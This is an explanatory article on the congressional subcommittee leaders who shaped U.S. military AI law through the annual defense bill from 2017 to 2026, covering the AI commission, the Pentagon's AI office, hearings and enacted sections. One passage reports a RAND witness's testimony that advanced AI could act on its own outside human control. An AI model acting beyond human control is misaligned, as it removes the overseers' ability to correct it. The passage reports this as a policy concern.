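# Armed Services subcommittee leaders and the law on military AI

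## Who leads the subcommittees and how they write law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which the United States Congress sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. It is named for the fiscal year it covers, so Congress debates the FY2027 NDAA in 2026. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and members who cannot pass a bill on its own often try to attach it to the NDAA. Much of the American law on military artificial intelligence was made this way. Congress usually uses a section of the NDAA to order the Defense Department (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) to appoint an official for AI, write a policy on it or report on its use.

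The House and Senate Armed Services committees write the bill, and both divide the work among subcommittees. The chair of a committee or subcommittee leads its majority-party members, and the ranking member leads its minority-party members. Defense technology falls mainly to one subcommittee in the House and two in the Senate, the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities ("Emerging Threats").

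### The leaders since 2017

In each cell the chair comes first and the ranking member second.

| Congress | House technology panel | Senate Cybersecurity | Senate Emerging Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | *Emerging Threats and Capabilities*: Elise Stefanik (R); Jim Langevin (D) | Mike Rounds (R); Bill Nelson (D) | Joni Ernst (R); Martin Heinrich (D) |
| 116th (2019–20) | *Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities*: Langevin (D); Stefanik (R) | Rounds (R); Joe Manchin (D) | Ernst (R); Gary Peters (D) |
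| 117th (2021–22) | *Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems*: Langevin (D); Stefanik (R), replaced in 2021 by Jim Banks (R) | Manchin (D); Rounds (R) | Mark Kelly (D); Ernst (R) |
| 118th (2023–24) | *Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*: Mike Gallagher (R) until April 2024, then Don Bacon (R); Ro Khanna (D) | Manchin (D); Rounds (R) | Kirsten Gillibrand (D); Ernst (R) |
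| 119th (2025–26) | *Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*: Bacon (R); Khanna (D) | Rounds (R); Jacky Rosen (D) | Ernst (R); Elissa Slotkin (D) |

The gavels have changed hands more often than the people have. Stefanik, a New York Republican, and Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, simply traded places when Democrats won the House in 2018. Rounds, a former governor of South Dakota, has led his party on the Cybersecurity panel for all five Congresses. He was chair in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees of the Committee on Armed Services* (2021), a roster for the 116th Congress, and ranking member under Manchin in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress*. Ernst, an Iowa Republican, has been just as constant on Emerging Threats, opposite five different Democrats. (Anyone checking the table should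 know that Ballotpedia's *US Senate Committee on Armed Services* has Kelly chairing that panel in the 118th Congress. The committee's own announcement has Gillibrand.)

The leadership changed twice in the middle of a term. Banks, of Indiana, took over from Stefanik in 2021, the year House Republicans elected her to their party leadership. Gallagher, of Wisconsin, resigned from Congress in April 2024, and Bacon, a Nebraskan and retired Air Force brigadier general, succeeded him. At the start of 2025, Bacon's office described him as "returning as Chair" in *Bacon Welcomes Members to Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*.

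### Where AI falls

The House Armed Services Committee broke up its intelligence and emerging threats panel in 2021 and gave cyber and technology policy their own subcommittee, chaired by Langevin. The subcommittee's remit explicitly includes defense policy, programs and accounts for artificial intelligence, along with cyber operations, information technology, software buying, the electromagnetic spectrum, and science and technology, according to Potomac Officers Club's *HASC Sets Up New Subcommittees to Focus on Cybersecurity, Intelligence, Special Ops*. Langevin had wanted such a panel for years, but worries about overlapping jurisdiction had held it up. He complained that some 80 committees and subcommittees shared responsibility for cyber policy. The panel changed its name slightly in 2023, as Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Armed Services* records,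 and Congress calls it CITI.

The Senate committee has never divided responsibility for AI so clearly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees*, a page from the 118th Congress, doesn't list AI among the duties of either the Cybersecurity or the Emerging Threats subcommittee. Cybersecurity oversees cyber forces, U.S. Cyber Command and the chief information officers of the Defense Department and the services. Emerging Threats oversees science and technology, the under secretary for research and engineering, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), special operations, intelligence and counterterrorism. CBRNE Central's copy of the assignments for the 117th Congress also gives Emerging Threats the budget's "technology base" research accounts. On paper, a research program in machine learning belongs to Emerging Threats, and AI that defends a military network belongs to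 Cybersecurity. It is less clear which subcommittee oversees a chatbot for staff officers or software that picks targets.

In practice, the division between the two panels is even less clear. For the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Rounds's Cybersecurity panel first met in closed session with Cyber Command, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and DARPA, which is listed under Emerging Threats. Ernst and Slotkin, who lead Emerging Threats, also sit on Cybersecurity. The committee's *Staff Directory* (2022) shows the lead majority aide for each panel also working for the other. This overlap probably matters more for an AI provision than the formal boundary does, since the same few aides may handle the text whichever panel claims it.

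### From hearing to signature

Many provisions begin as complaints at hearings. At the March 2025 hearing, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems, told Rounds's panel that the committee had tried in several NDAAs to make the Defense Department put its data in a form AI can use, and that it had to do more. Scale AI would stand to gain from such a rule. Other provisions start as requests from the department or as separate bills that a member hopes to fold into the NDAA, such as Stefanik's 2018 bill for a national commission on AI.

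The next stage is the subcommittee mark, the portion of the defense bill that a subcommittee drafts. In the House, the chair's staff write it, usually in consultation with the ranking member's staff, and the committee publishes it as a "print" before anyone votes. A mark can contain both proposed law and directive report language, in which the committee tells the Defense Department to brief it or send it a report. The department generally complies with report language, but it is not statute, so a member who says they "required" something of the Pentagon may mean only that the committee asked for a briefing or report. When a House subcommittee votes on its mark, members mostly save their amendments for the full committee.

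There the print becomes one piece of a much larger bill. Members file hundreds of amendments, too many to debate in the single long day that the House committee usually allows. Aides from the two parties therefore group the amendments nobody objects to into blocks, and the committee adopts each block in one vote. An amendment on AI can enter the bill this way without debate. In 2025 both committees had approved their drafts by mid-July, as Shane (2025) reported in *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms*.

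Each chamber then takes its bill to the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee, an arm of the majority leadership, decides which further amendments get a vote. In the Senate, a single objection can hold up an amendment, so the bill's managers assemble a package that every senator will tolerate. The Senate approved its FY2026 bill by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Bargaining between the chambers sometimes starts before both have finished the floor stage. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the whole House had passed with one that only the Senate committee had approved.

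In the last step, House and Senate negotiators settle on a single compromise text before the final votes. The chairs and ranking members of the two full committees run this negotiation, largely in private. They can drop a section that one chamber passed, rewrite it, or add something that neither chamber voted on. MeriTalk reported that the FY2026 text, more than 3,000 pages long, came out on a Sunday night in December 2025. The House passed it that same week, the Senate followed, and President Trump signed it on December 18. By this stage, a subcommittee chair who dislikes the changes to a section can vote against the whole defense bill but has little other recourse.

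This makes it hard to tell who wrote a provision, especially in the Senate. The House committee streams its markup, the meeting at which it amends and approves the bill, and publishes the subcommittee prints and the amendments with their sponsors' names. Readers can usually find out whether a sentence on AI was in the CITI print, came from a member's amendment or was added later. The Senate committee does most of its markup in closed session and does not publish its subcommittees' drafts. The public gets a finished bill, a summary and a report, and the sections on AI don't identify the panel or senator that added them. When the committee announced the filing of its FY2027 bill in June 2026, it did so in the names of its chairman, Roger Wicker, and its ranking member, Jack Reed. To connect a section with Rounds or Manchin, a reader has to match it to a bill the senator introduced earlier or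 to a floor amendment, or trust the senator's press release.

Press releases are poor evidence of who wrote a provision. Ripon Advance's account of what Representative Zach Nunn of Iowa won in the FY2026 act groups together provisions "led or backed" by him, though his role in them varied. They include his own amendment, a bill he sponsored, and a bill on benefits for firefighters' families that he cosponsored with well over a hundred colleagues.

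### What a chair controls

A subcommittee chair chooses the panel's subjects and most of its witnesses. At his first hearing as chair, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of War* (2023), Gallagher asked the panel to consider whether the Pentagon was ready for an invasion of Taiwan that he said had already begun in cyberspace, which technologies would win a future war and what kept the department from adopting them, and whether the department had organized its cyber forces sensibly. He also said he might give his own question time to members who arrived early. A chair controls the first draft of the mark as well. This gives the chair more influence than choosing subjects or witnesses, because text already in the mark stays in unless someone works to remove it.

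The ranking member has a weaker position than the chair. Ranking members make an opening statement, usually get to suggest a witness, and can offer amendments like any other member. Their main leverage is over the blocks of agreed amendments, because any item the minority's aides will not clear needs a separate debate and vote. The panels are also small and fairly friendly, which helps. Rounds called his "very bipartisan" at the March 2025 hearing on harnessing AI, and the record of the public session lists only two senators as present, Rounds and Rosen. In her opening statement, Rosen said that AI was arriving in a world "without guardrails" and that the department needed more people who understood it.

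Both leaders hold their posts at the discretion of others. Mike Rogers, chairman of the full House Armed Services Committee, announced Bacon's appointment in the committee's *Rogers Welcomes Members to HASC for 119th Congress*. When Wicker took over the Senate committee, he wrote in *Wicker Named Chairman of Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025) that guiding the defense bill through Congress was the full-committee chairman's job. A technology subcommittee also doesn't have jurisdiction over everything that involves technology. At Gallagher's first hearing, Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, took care to separate his advice on cyber forces, which CITI oversees, from his advice on buying long-range missiles, which it does not. An autonomous weapon can easily fall under one subcommittee as a matter of AI policy and under another as a purchase.

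The subcommittees do not control some of the most disputed AI provisions proposed for the defense bill. In 2025 President Trump and leading Republicans in Congress wanted the FY2026 NDAA to override state laws on AI. The Senate had already kept the idea out of that summer's tax and spending package, and opposition from both parties kept it out of the defense bill too. Trump turned to an executive order instead. MeriTalk reported that outcome and also that negotiators had left out the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make American chipmakers offer their products to domestic buyers before selling abroad. The bill did include AI sections closer to the subcommittees' work, such as one requiring a department-wide policy on AI security. But party leaders and the White House fought over state law, and Bacon and Rounds did not have the power to decide it.

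Export controls on chips are a clearer case because one can name the person with the veto. In the Senate, export controls belong to the Banking Committee. By July 2026 there was a push to put three measures aimed at China into the FY2027 bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Banking chairman, backed them for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the measures needed, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main measure would stop Nvidia and its rivals from selling Blackwell-class chips, which are among the most powerful for AI, to China for at least 18 months. Its champion is Senator Jim Banks, who was the ranking member of the House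 technology panel in 2021 and now sits on Senate Armed Services. Neither post gave him the power to put the measure in the bill without Scott's approval.

### January 2027

Almost all of these positions will change hands when the 120th Congress meets. In the elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats flipped nine Republican Senate seats and won at least 259 of the 435 House seats. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) predicts that Adam Smith of Washington, who chaired the House committee from 2019 to 2023, will chair it again, and that Reed will chair the Senate committee.

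Bacon is retiring at the end of this Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense*. Khanna is the senior Democrat on CITI and the obvious candidate for its chair. In the Senate, Rosen is in the same position on Cybersecurity, as is Slotkin on Emerging Threats. Rounds won a third term, the Associated Press reported in *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026), and could return as ranking member, a job he held for four years under Manchin. Ernst did not seek another term, so Emerging Threats will have a new senior Republican for the first time since 2017.

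Neither committee had announced its subcommittee leaders by early December 2026, and the Senate committee did not publish its last set until January 24, 2025. Senior members can also choose to lead a different subcommittee. The Arms Control Association could not say who would lead the House panel on nuclear forces, because that depends on whether John Garamendi of California would rather keep the panel he has. In the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026), Smith proposed bringing back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations. He listed the war with Iran, favoritism in contracts and the cost of weapons among the things he wants to look into, but did not mention AI.

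## The AI commission and the Pentagon's AI office, 2017 to 2022

In January 2018 the House technology panel, then led by Elise Stefanik, held a hearing that the House Armed Services Committee published as *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019). Ten weeks later Stefanik introduced a bill to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body of outside experts who would study AI and advise Congress and the president.

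The bill was unlikely to pass on its own. The House sent it to Armed Services and several other committees, including Foreign Affairs and Science, according to ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018). BillTrack50 (2018) lists Jim Langevin, her ranking member, among its eight cosponsors. Joni Ernst, who chaired the Senate Emerging Threats subcommittee, introduced a bill for the same commission that May with Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat. The Senate bill died in the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018).

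### The FY2019 act

The FY2019 NDAA revived Stefanik's proposal for a commission and made it law, although she had controlled her panel's draft of the bill and the commission was not in it. That draft, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2018), proposed an AI oversight council inside the Defense Department. Its section 1051 ordered a review of military AI by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the secretary. The panel approved the draft unanimously, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Panel Includes AI Oversight, Bolstered Cyber Partnerships For DoD*. In the final act, section 1051 creates the commission, so someone apparently replaced the review with Stefanik's proposal after the panel voted.

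Even so, there is a strong case for crediting her with the commission. She had written the bill months before. The American Institute of Physics called her "the key lawmaker behind" the provision, and Langevin credited her leadership. President Trump signed the act in August 2018 at Fort Drum, in her district. The act provided $10 million for the commission's first year, according to *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (Edwards, 2018).

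Section 238 of the same act has lasted longer, and it probably came from the Senate. The House panel's print has no equivalent, but the Senate's bill had a section with the same title, "Joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition activities." Ernst's subcommittee handled research, and its ranking member was Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Either senator could plausibly have written the section, but this does not prove that either did.

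The section gave the secretary of defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the department's work on AI, as Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2018) explained. That official had to write a strategic plan and work with industry and universities. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, noted that the official also had to recommend ways of recruiting and keeping talent, and to develop ethical and legal policies for AI.

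Section 238 also defined artificial intelligence, in five alternative ways. A system or technique counts as AI if it meets any one of them:

1. It performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or it learns from experience and improves when exposed to data.
2. It solves tasks that require human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
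3. Its designers meant it to think or act like a human.
4. It is a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
5. Its designers meant it to act rationally, as a software agent or robot does when it perceives, plans and acts to reach a goal.

Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces the wording of the last four definitions. The fourth is broad enough to cover much ordinary statistical software. Congress seems to have expected the department to want its own definition, because the section also required the secretary to adopt one for internal use within a year.

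The panel came to focus mainly on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which neither section created. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan had ordered it set up in June 2018, about seven weeks before the act became law.

### The December 2018 hearing

In December, Stefanik called Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, and Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, to testify on how all this fitted together. Deasy's office ran the JAIC. The JAIC then had nearly 30 people, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). Its first projects were to predict when equipment would need maintenance and to help with disaster relief.

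Stefanik asked whether the United States was already behind in AI. Porter said it was ahead but in danger of losing the lead. Stefanik cut in to ask how anyone measured that, and Porter pointed mainly to academic talent, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation had funded for decades. Stefanik also raised the "hundreds" of AI projects that Shanahan had described to the committee. Deasy replied that some were closer to business analytics than to machine learning. That was fair, but many of them would probably still have counted as AI under section 238's definition.

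Langevin had complained at a roundtable that June of the department's "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI. Now he asked Deasy how the department would make sure it owned the data collected under its authority. Deasy talked about data formats and cloud storage, and Langevin told him he hadn't answered the question. Deasy then said that the center was too new to have faced the problem and that the department would have to settle ownership case by case.

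Other members asked about practical obstacles, and nobody asked about autonomous weapons. Ralph Abraham of Louisiana asked who would own the algorithms, and Deasy confirmed that companies would own some of those they had supplied to Project Maven, the department's pathfinder AI project. Don Bacon, who was not on the panel's roster but would later chair its successor, asked whether the rules for buying technology needed to change. Deasy thought they did. He said the rules often required him to describe an end state a year or two away when he was trying to define the next 90 to 120 days. In a written answer to Rick Larsen of Washington, Deasy called the shortage of people with AI skills "a critical shortfall" and suggested that the department needed several thousand.

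Langevin and Stefanik swapped roles on the panel a few weeks later, but its agenda hardly changed. Its first mark under Langevin, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense* (2019), called for an AI education strategy to address the shortage Deasy had described. It also called for a twice-yearly report on the JAIC, which the panel had been asking about. Both provisions became law.

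### The commission's advice

Stefanik's commission had 15 members. The secretaries of defense and commerce picked three, and the chairs and ranking members of six full committees picked the rest. Neither Stefanik nor Langevin chose any of them. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology far better than most officials did, but their employers stood to sell more of it if the Pentagon took their advice.

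The commission published an interim report in November 2019 and then began sending Congress batches of recommendations timed for the defense bill. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress* reported that one batch in the summer of 2020 contained 35. These batches probably gave the commission more influence than its much longer final report of March 2021, because staff could use the proposals while still drafting the bill. Langevin's panel heard from commissioners in September 2020 and, in a joint hearing with a House Oversight subcommittee, in March 2021.

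The commission wanted the JAIC's director to report to the department's top leadership, and Congress largely agreed. The commission also wanted a committee of senior leaders to steer work on emerging technology. Congress authorized one but let the secretary decide whether to set it up. Congress did not create the national academy that the commission's final report proposed for training civilian technologists. The final report also opposed a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

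### The FY2021 act

The commission's influence is easiest to see in the FY2021 NDAA, which became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. The enacted text in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) has six sections on AI and emerging technology. Two of them match sections in the panel's draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H R 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*.

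| Enacted section | What it does | In the House panel's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | Adds AI standards, and the careers of service members posted to the JAIC, to the twice-yearly report | No |
| 232 | Has the JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary; widens the center's access to data | Yes, as section 215 |
| 233 | Creates a board of advisors for the JAIC | Yes, as section 218, in a different form |
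| 234 | Orders at least five uses of AI in management, such as personnel or auditing | No |
| 235 | Orders an assessment of whether the department can buy ethically developed AI | No |
| 236 | Lets the secretary set up a steering committee on emerging technology | No |

The panel had wanted a bigger change than it got. Its draft made the deputy secretary personally responsible for coordinating AI and gave that official authority over the JAIC, with no end date. Under the enacted section 232, the JAIC's director reported directly to the deputy secretary for two years, after which the arrangement would lapse unless the deputy secretary chose to keep it and told Congress. The draft also proposed a board of directors "over the JAIC" made up of senior officials and outsiders. Section 233 instead created a board of outside experts with only an advisory role.

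Still, section 232 strengthened the 2018 law. Under the original text, the coordinating official had to carry out a list of duties only "to the degree practicable," and Congress struck those words. It also gave the secretary 180 days to issue rules ensuring that the JAIC's director could find, obtain and reuse data and models from across the armed forces. In 2018 Langevin had asked about ownership of data, which is slightly different from access, but his panel had put data access in its draft, so these rules are one of the better examples of its concerns becoming law. Elsewhere in the act, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021), Congress gave the director authority to buy AI directly, which partly addressed Deasy's complaint about slow purchasing.

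The ethics section, Section 235, required much less. It gave the secretary 180 days to assess whether the department had the ability, resources and expertise to make sure that AI it acquired "is ethically and responsibly developed." A briefing to Congress had to follow within 30 days. The section did not define those words, set a standard for suppliers or forbid any purchase. The department could comply fully even if it reported that it lacked the expertise. The board of advisors also had to advise on ethics, but the department could ignore its advice.

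### Langevin's last two years

As chair of the House Armed Services Committee's new CITI subcommittee, Langevin also oversaw nearly all defense-wide research spending outside missile defense. But his influence on the law in these years is much clearer on cyber than on AI. He had served on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a separate body that Congress created in 2018, and had helped write its proposal for a national cyber director into the FY2021 act.

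The FY2022 act required the department to review where it could use AI and to set measures of progress. These requirements fell within CITI's remit and followed the commission's thinking, but that is not enough to show that Langevin wrote them. He retired from Congress at the end of 2022.

The department itself, not Congress, made the largest change to its AI organization in this period. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), and in 2022 the new office absorbed the JAIC, the department's chief data officer and its in-house software team, the Defense Digital Service. The merger came before the two-year reporting rule ran out, but section 232 still applied because its drafters had defined the JAIC to include "any successor." The new officer also reported to the deputy secretary, so the line of command the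 panel had asked for in 2020 continued after the merger.

### The Senate leaders

Ernst has the strongest claim to a direct role in the Senate's work on this, because she sponsored the Senate version of the commission bill. In March 2019 she and her new ranking member, Gary Peters of Michigan, held a hearing published as *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2019). They heard from DARPA, the JAIC and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. A few months earlier, the House panel had heard only from the officials overseeing that work.

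Heinrich, Peters and Mark Kelly of Arizona each led their party on the Senate Emerging Threats subcommittee, but they did most of their technology work elsewhere. Heinrich's most visible work on AI came after he left the ranking seat, when he co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019 with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. Peters's main AI laws came through the Homeland Security Committee, which he chaired from 2021. One of them, passed in 2022, requires AI training for federal employees who buy technology. Kelly, who chaired Emerging Threats in 2021 and 2022, put more of his effort into semiconductors and the CHIPS Act.

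### Did the department change?

The first outside assessment of the 2018 law came from a study of the department's AI work that section 238 had required. The JAIC commissioned the study from RAND, a research organization, which concluded in December 2019 that the department had not given the center the visibility, authority or resources to do its job. The finding reflects poorly on the law, but it also helps explain why Congress returned to the subject so soon, and sections 232 and 233 seem to be a response to it.

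Later audits suggest that the stronger law did not fix everything. In March 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department's AI strategy lacked some elements of a full strategy, including a complete account of resources. GAO also found gaps in the department's inventory of AI projects, so officials still had no reliable list more than three years after Deasy had questioned what belonged among the "hundreds" of projects. In December 2023 GAO reported that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, though Congress had been ordering work on AI education since 2019. The department broadly accepted GAO's recommendations both times.

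The statutes changed who reported to whom and gave the JAIC powers it had lacked. The evidence that they changed how the armed forces build or buy AI is much weaker. At least one member, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, was still dissatisfied in June 2026. His proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would rewrite section 238 so that the CDAO also prepares the department for artificial general intelligence, which the amendment defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields. It would also require the secretary to assess how well the CDAO had carried out its duties under the section and to identify "specific deficiencies" in its structure, staffing and results.

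## From hearings to statute, 2021 to 2025

Mike Gallagher took over the CITI subcommittee in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the AI legislation that Congress has passed since that release has been in the annual defense bill, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The technology panels held several hearings on AI in the same period, and some of what their witnesses asked for later became law, though it is hard to show that the hearings were the reason.

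### The hearings of 2023

Gallagher's February hearing on the future of war covered AI among other technologies. One witness was Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the weapons maker Anduril and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He argued that American forces relied on small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft, which China had learned how to destroy. He wanted Congress to buy large quantities of cheaper, more autonomous systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript. Anduril makes systems of that kind. Six months later the Defense Department announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of such systems, which Congress had not ordered.

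The other witnesses were Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, and Peter Singer, a strategist who also writes fiction about future wars. Montgomery asked whether the country needed a separate cyber force, like the recently created Space Force. Singer wanted war games that the American side could lose, and he wanted to make it easier for small companies to sell to the military.

Khanna arrived late, so Seth Moulton of Massachusetts gave the Democrats' opening statement. Gallagher called himself a conservative and Khanna a progressive, but said they agreed that the department could do better at innovation. They disagreed mostly about money. When the full committee approved its FY2024 bill by 58 votes to 1 that June, Khanna cast the one vote against it because he thought the total was too high, even though the bill included his own subcommittee's mark.

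Gallagher held a hearing on AI on the battlefield in July. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, argued that the military was wasting most of the data it produced. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, spoke about testing and governance. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, spoke about competition with China.

In the Senate, Manchin and Rounds had heard in April from Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, and from executives of two defense contractors, Palantir and Shift5. Rounds asked about a recent open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and none of the witnesses supported the pause. Manchin asked them to send the panel recommendations for legislation. The Senate panels' drafts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers influenced them.

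### What became law in 2023 and 2024

Rounds has the clearest claim to AI provisions in the FY2024 act, though he probably owes them less to his subcommittee than to his other work on AI. In 2023 he, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young of Indiana led the Senate's bipartisan effort on AI and sponsored a package of AI amendments to the defense bill. Schumer's position as majority leader surely helped, and the final act included two of the group's proposals, a "bug bounty" program that pays outsiders to find flaws in AI models and a study of weaknesses in military AI.

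Other AI sections had little to do with the technology panels. A pilot program on planning aerial refueling with AI came from the House bill, according to *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, by the law firm Akin. The House Readiness subcommittee handles logistics, which includes refueling.

Gallagher's best-documented AI provision became law in December 2024, eight months after he resigned from Congress. In late 2023 he and Khanna had introduced the Five AIs Act, which would have had the department coordinate work on AI with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The following year, Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* reported that the Senate's package and the House bill both included a revised version. The final FY2025 act set up a working group with allies. The Five AIs Act and its sponsors are on record, so this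 account doesn't depend on witness testimony.

The 2023 hearings are less clearly a source of two other parts of the FY2025 act. One required the department to plan for the cost of data when it budgets for AI programs, which is close to what Wang had wanted. But Langevin and the Pentagon's own officials had been discussing problems with data since 2018, so Scale AI was not the only influence. The other ordered an independent study of how to organize cyber forces, including the option of a separate service, which Montgomery had raised. Morgan Luttrell of Texas, a member of Gallagher's panel, sponsored the House version, and Kirsten Gillibrand pushed for the study in the Senate.

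Manchin's influence on AI law in his four years as subcommittee chair is hard to find. In late 2022 Congress ordered a roadmap for adopting AI in cyber operations, which fell within his subcommittee's jurisdiction, but the public record does not show whether he, Rounds or someone else wrote the provision. His most ambitious AI bill, which he proposed with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska in July 2024 as chairman of the Senate Energy Committee, would have created a large AI research program at the Energy Department. It did not pass, and he left the Senate the following January.

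The leaders of the Senate Emerging Threats subcommittee did little more on AI in these years. Gillibrand, who chaired it in 2023 and 2024, put more effort into the cyber workforce, including scholarships for students who agree to work for the department. Ernst worked mainly on research grants for small businesses. Elissa Slotkin, who had sat on Gallagher's panel as a House member, became the ranking member in 2025 and did her main work on military AI in 2026.

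### The March 2025 hearing and Rounds's two bills

The open session of the Senate Cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing on March 25, 2025 lasted less than an hour. Four months later, Rounds introduced two bills on subjects the session had covered.

The hearing was supposed to be about AI in cyber operations, but Jim Mitre of RAND spent his opening statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript he describes five problems that AGI could create:

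- It could give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond.
- It could shift power more gradually, toward the countries that adopt it best.
- It could show amateurs how to build dangerous weapons.
- It could act on its own, outside human control.
- The race to build it could itself start a war.

Rounds replied that the United States could not slow down and asked how it could still stay aware of the dangers. Mitre advised the government to find out what current models could do, experiment with them, and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control. Later he said that the department's main failing was not anticipating where AI would be in a few years.

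The two company witnesses had more immediate concerns. Dan Tadross of Scale AI said that China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labeling data in the previous year, compared with less than $100 million by the US government. He also said that the military routinely wiped or shelved the hard drives from its exercises. David Ferris of Cohere, which builds language models for governments and businesses, suggested letting contracting officers buy more AI without a competition. Rosen wanted guardrails and benchmarks. Tadross told her that most large models had inflated scores on public benchmarks because they had already been trained on the questions. He said his company was building private tests with the department's AI office.

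Near the end, Rounds asked whether industry and the department had "a safe space" where they could regularly trade questions and ideas. After a silence, Mitre said this happened only ad hoc. He thought people with security clearances needed a forum to discuss sensitive matters. Ferris agreed and added that knowing whom to approach was part of the reason people like him stayed in their jobs.

Rounds's *S. 2606* (2025), introduced on July 31, looks like a response to that exchange. It would have required the commander of Cyber Command to write a roadmap for working with industry on AI for cyber operations. The stated purpose was to bring together AI developers, cybersecurity experts and government offices and help them exchange information. The roadmap would have had to cover security clearances for companies, which Mitre had touched on, and ways of contracting with them, a subject close to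 Ferris's. It would also have had to consider whether to set up a new center. Cyber Command would have had until August 1, 2026 to finish the roadmap and until November 1 to brief Congress.

These parallels make it plausible that the hearing shaped the bill, but they do not prove it. The bill does not mention the hearing. Cyber Command, DARPA and the department's AI office, which all have roles in the bill, had briefed the panel in private just before the open session, and any of them could have suggested a roadmap. The timing is also odd, because the Senate committee had already approved its defense bill on July 9, by 26 votes to 1, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*. A legislative tracker's page, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2606* (2025), lists that defense bill as a companion to S. 2606. Rounds may therefore have been sponsoring text that was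 already in the committee's draft.

The roadmap apparently did not become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a guide to selected provisions, lists nothing like it in the act's cyberspace title. The closest provision, section 1542, adds AI to the annual review of Cyber Command's budget. Reviewers must check whether the command's AI spending matches the milestones in the department's roadmap for adopting AI in cyber operations, which appears to be the roadmap Congress ordered in 2022. Section 1542 does not create the forum Rounds had asked about.

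Much more of his other bill, introduced the same day, became law. *S. 2604* (2025) would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee with the same officials as members. Both versions name the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs as co-chairs, and both require the department to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, report by January 31, 2027 and close it at the end of 2027. Much of the list of technologies to study, from "frontier and world models" to neuromorphic computing (chips modeled on the brain), is nearly word for word the same.

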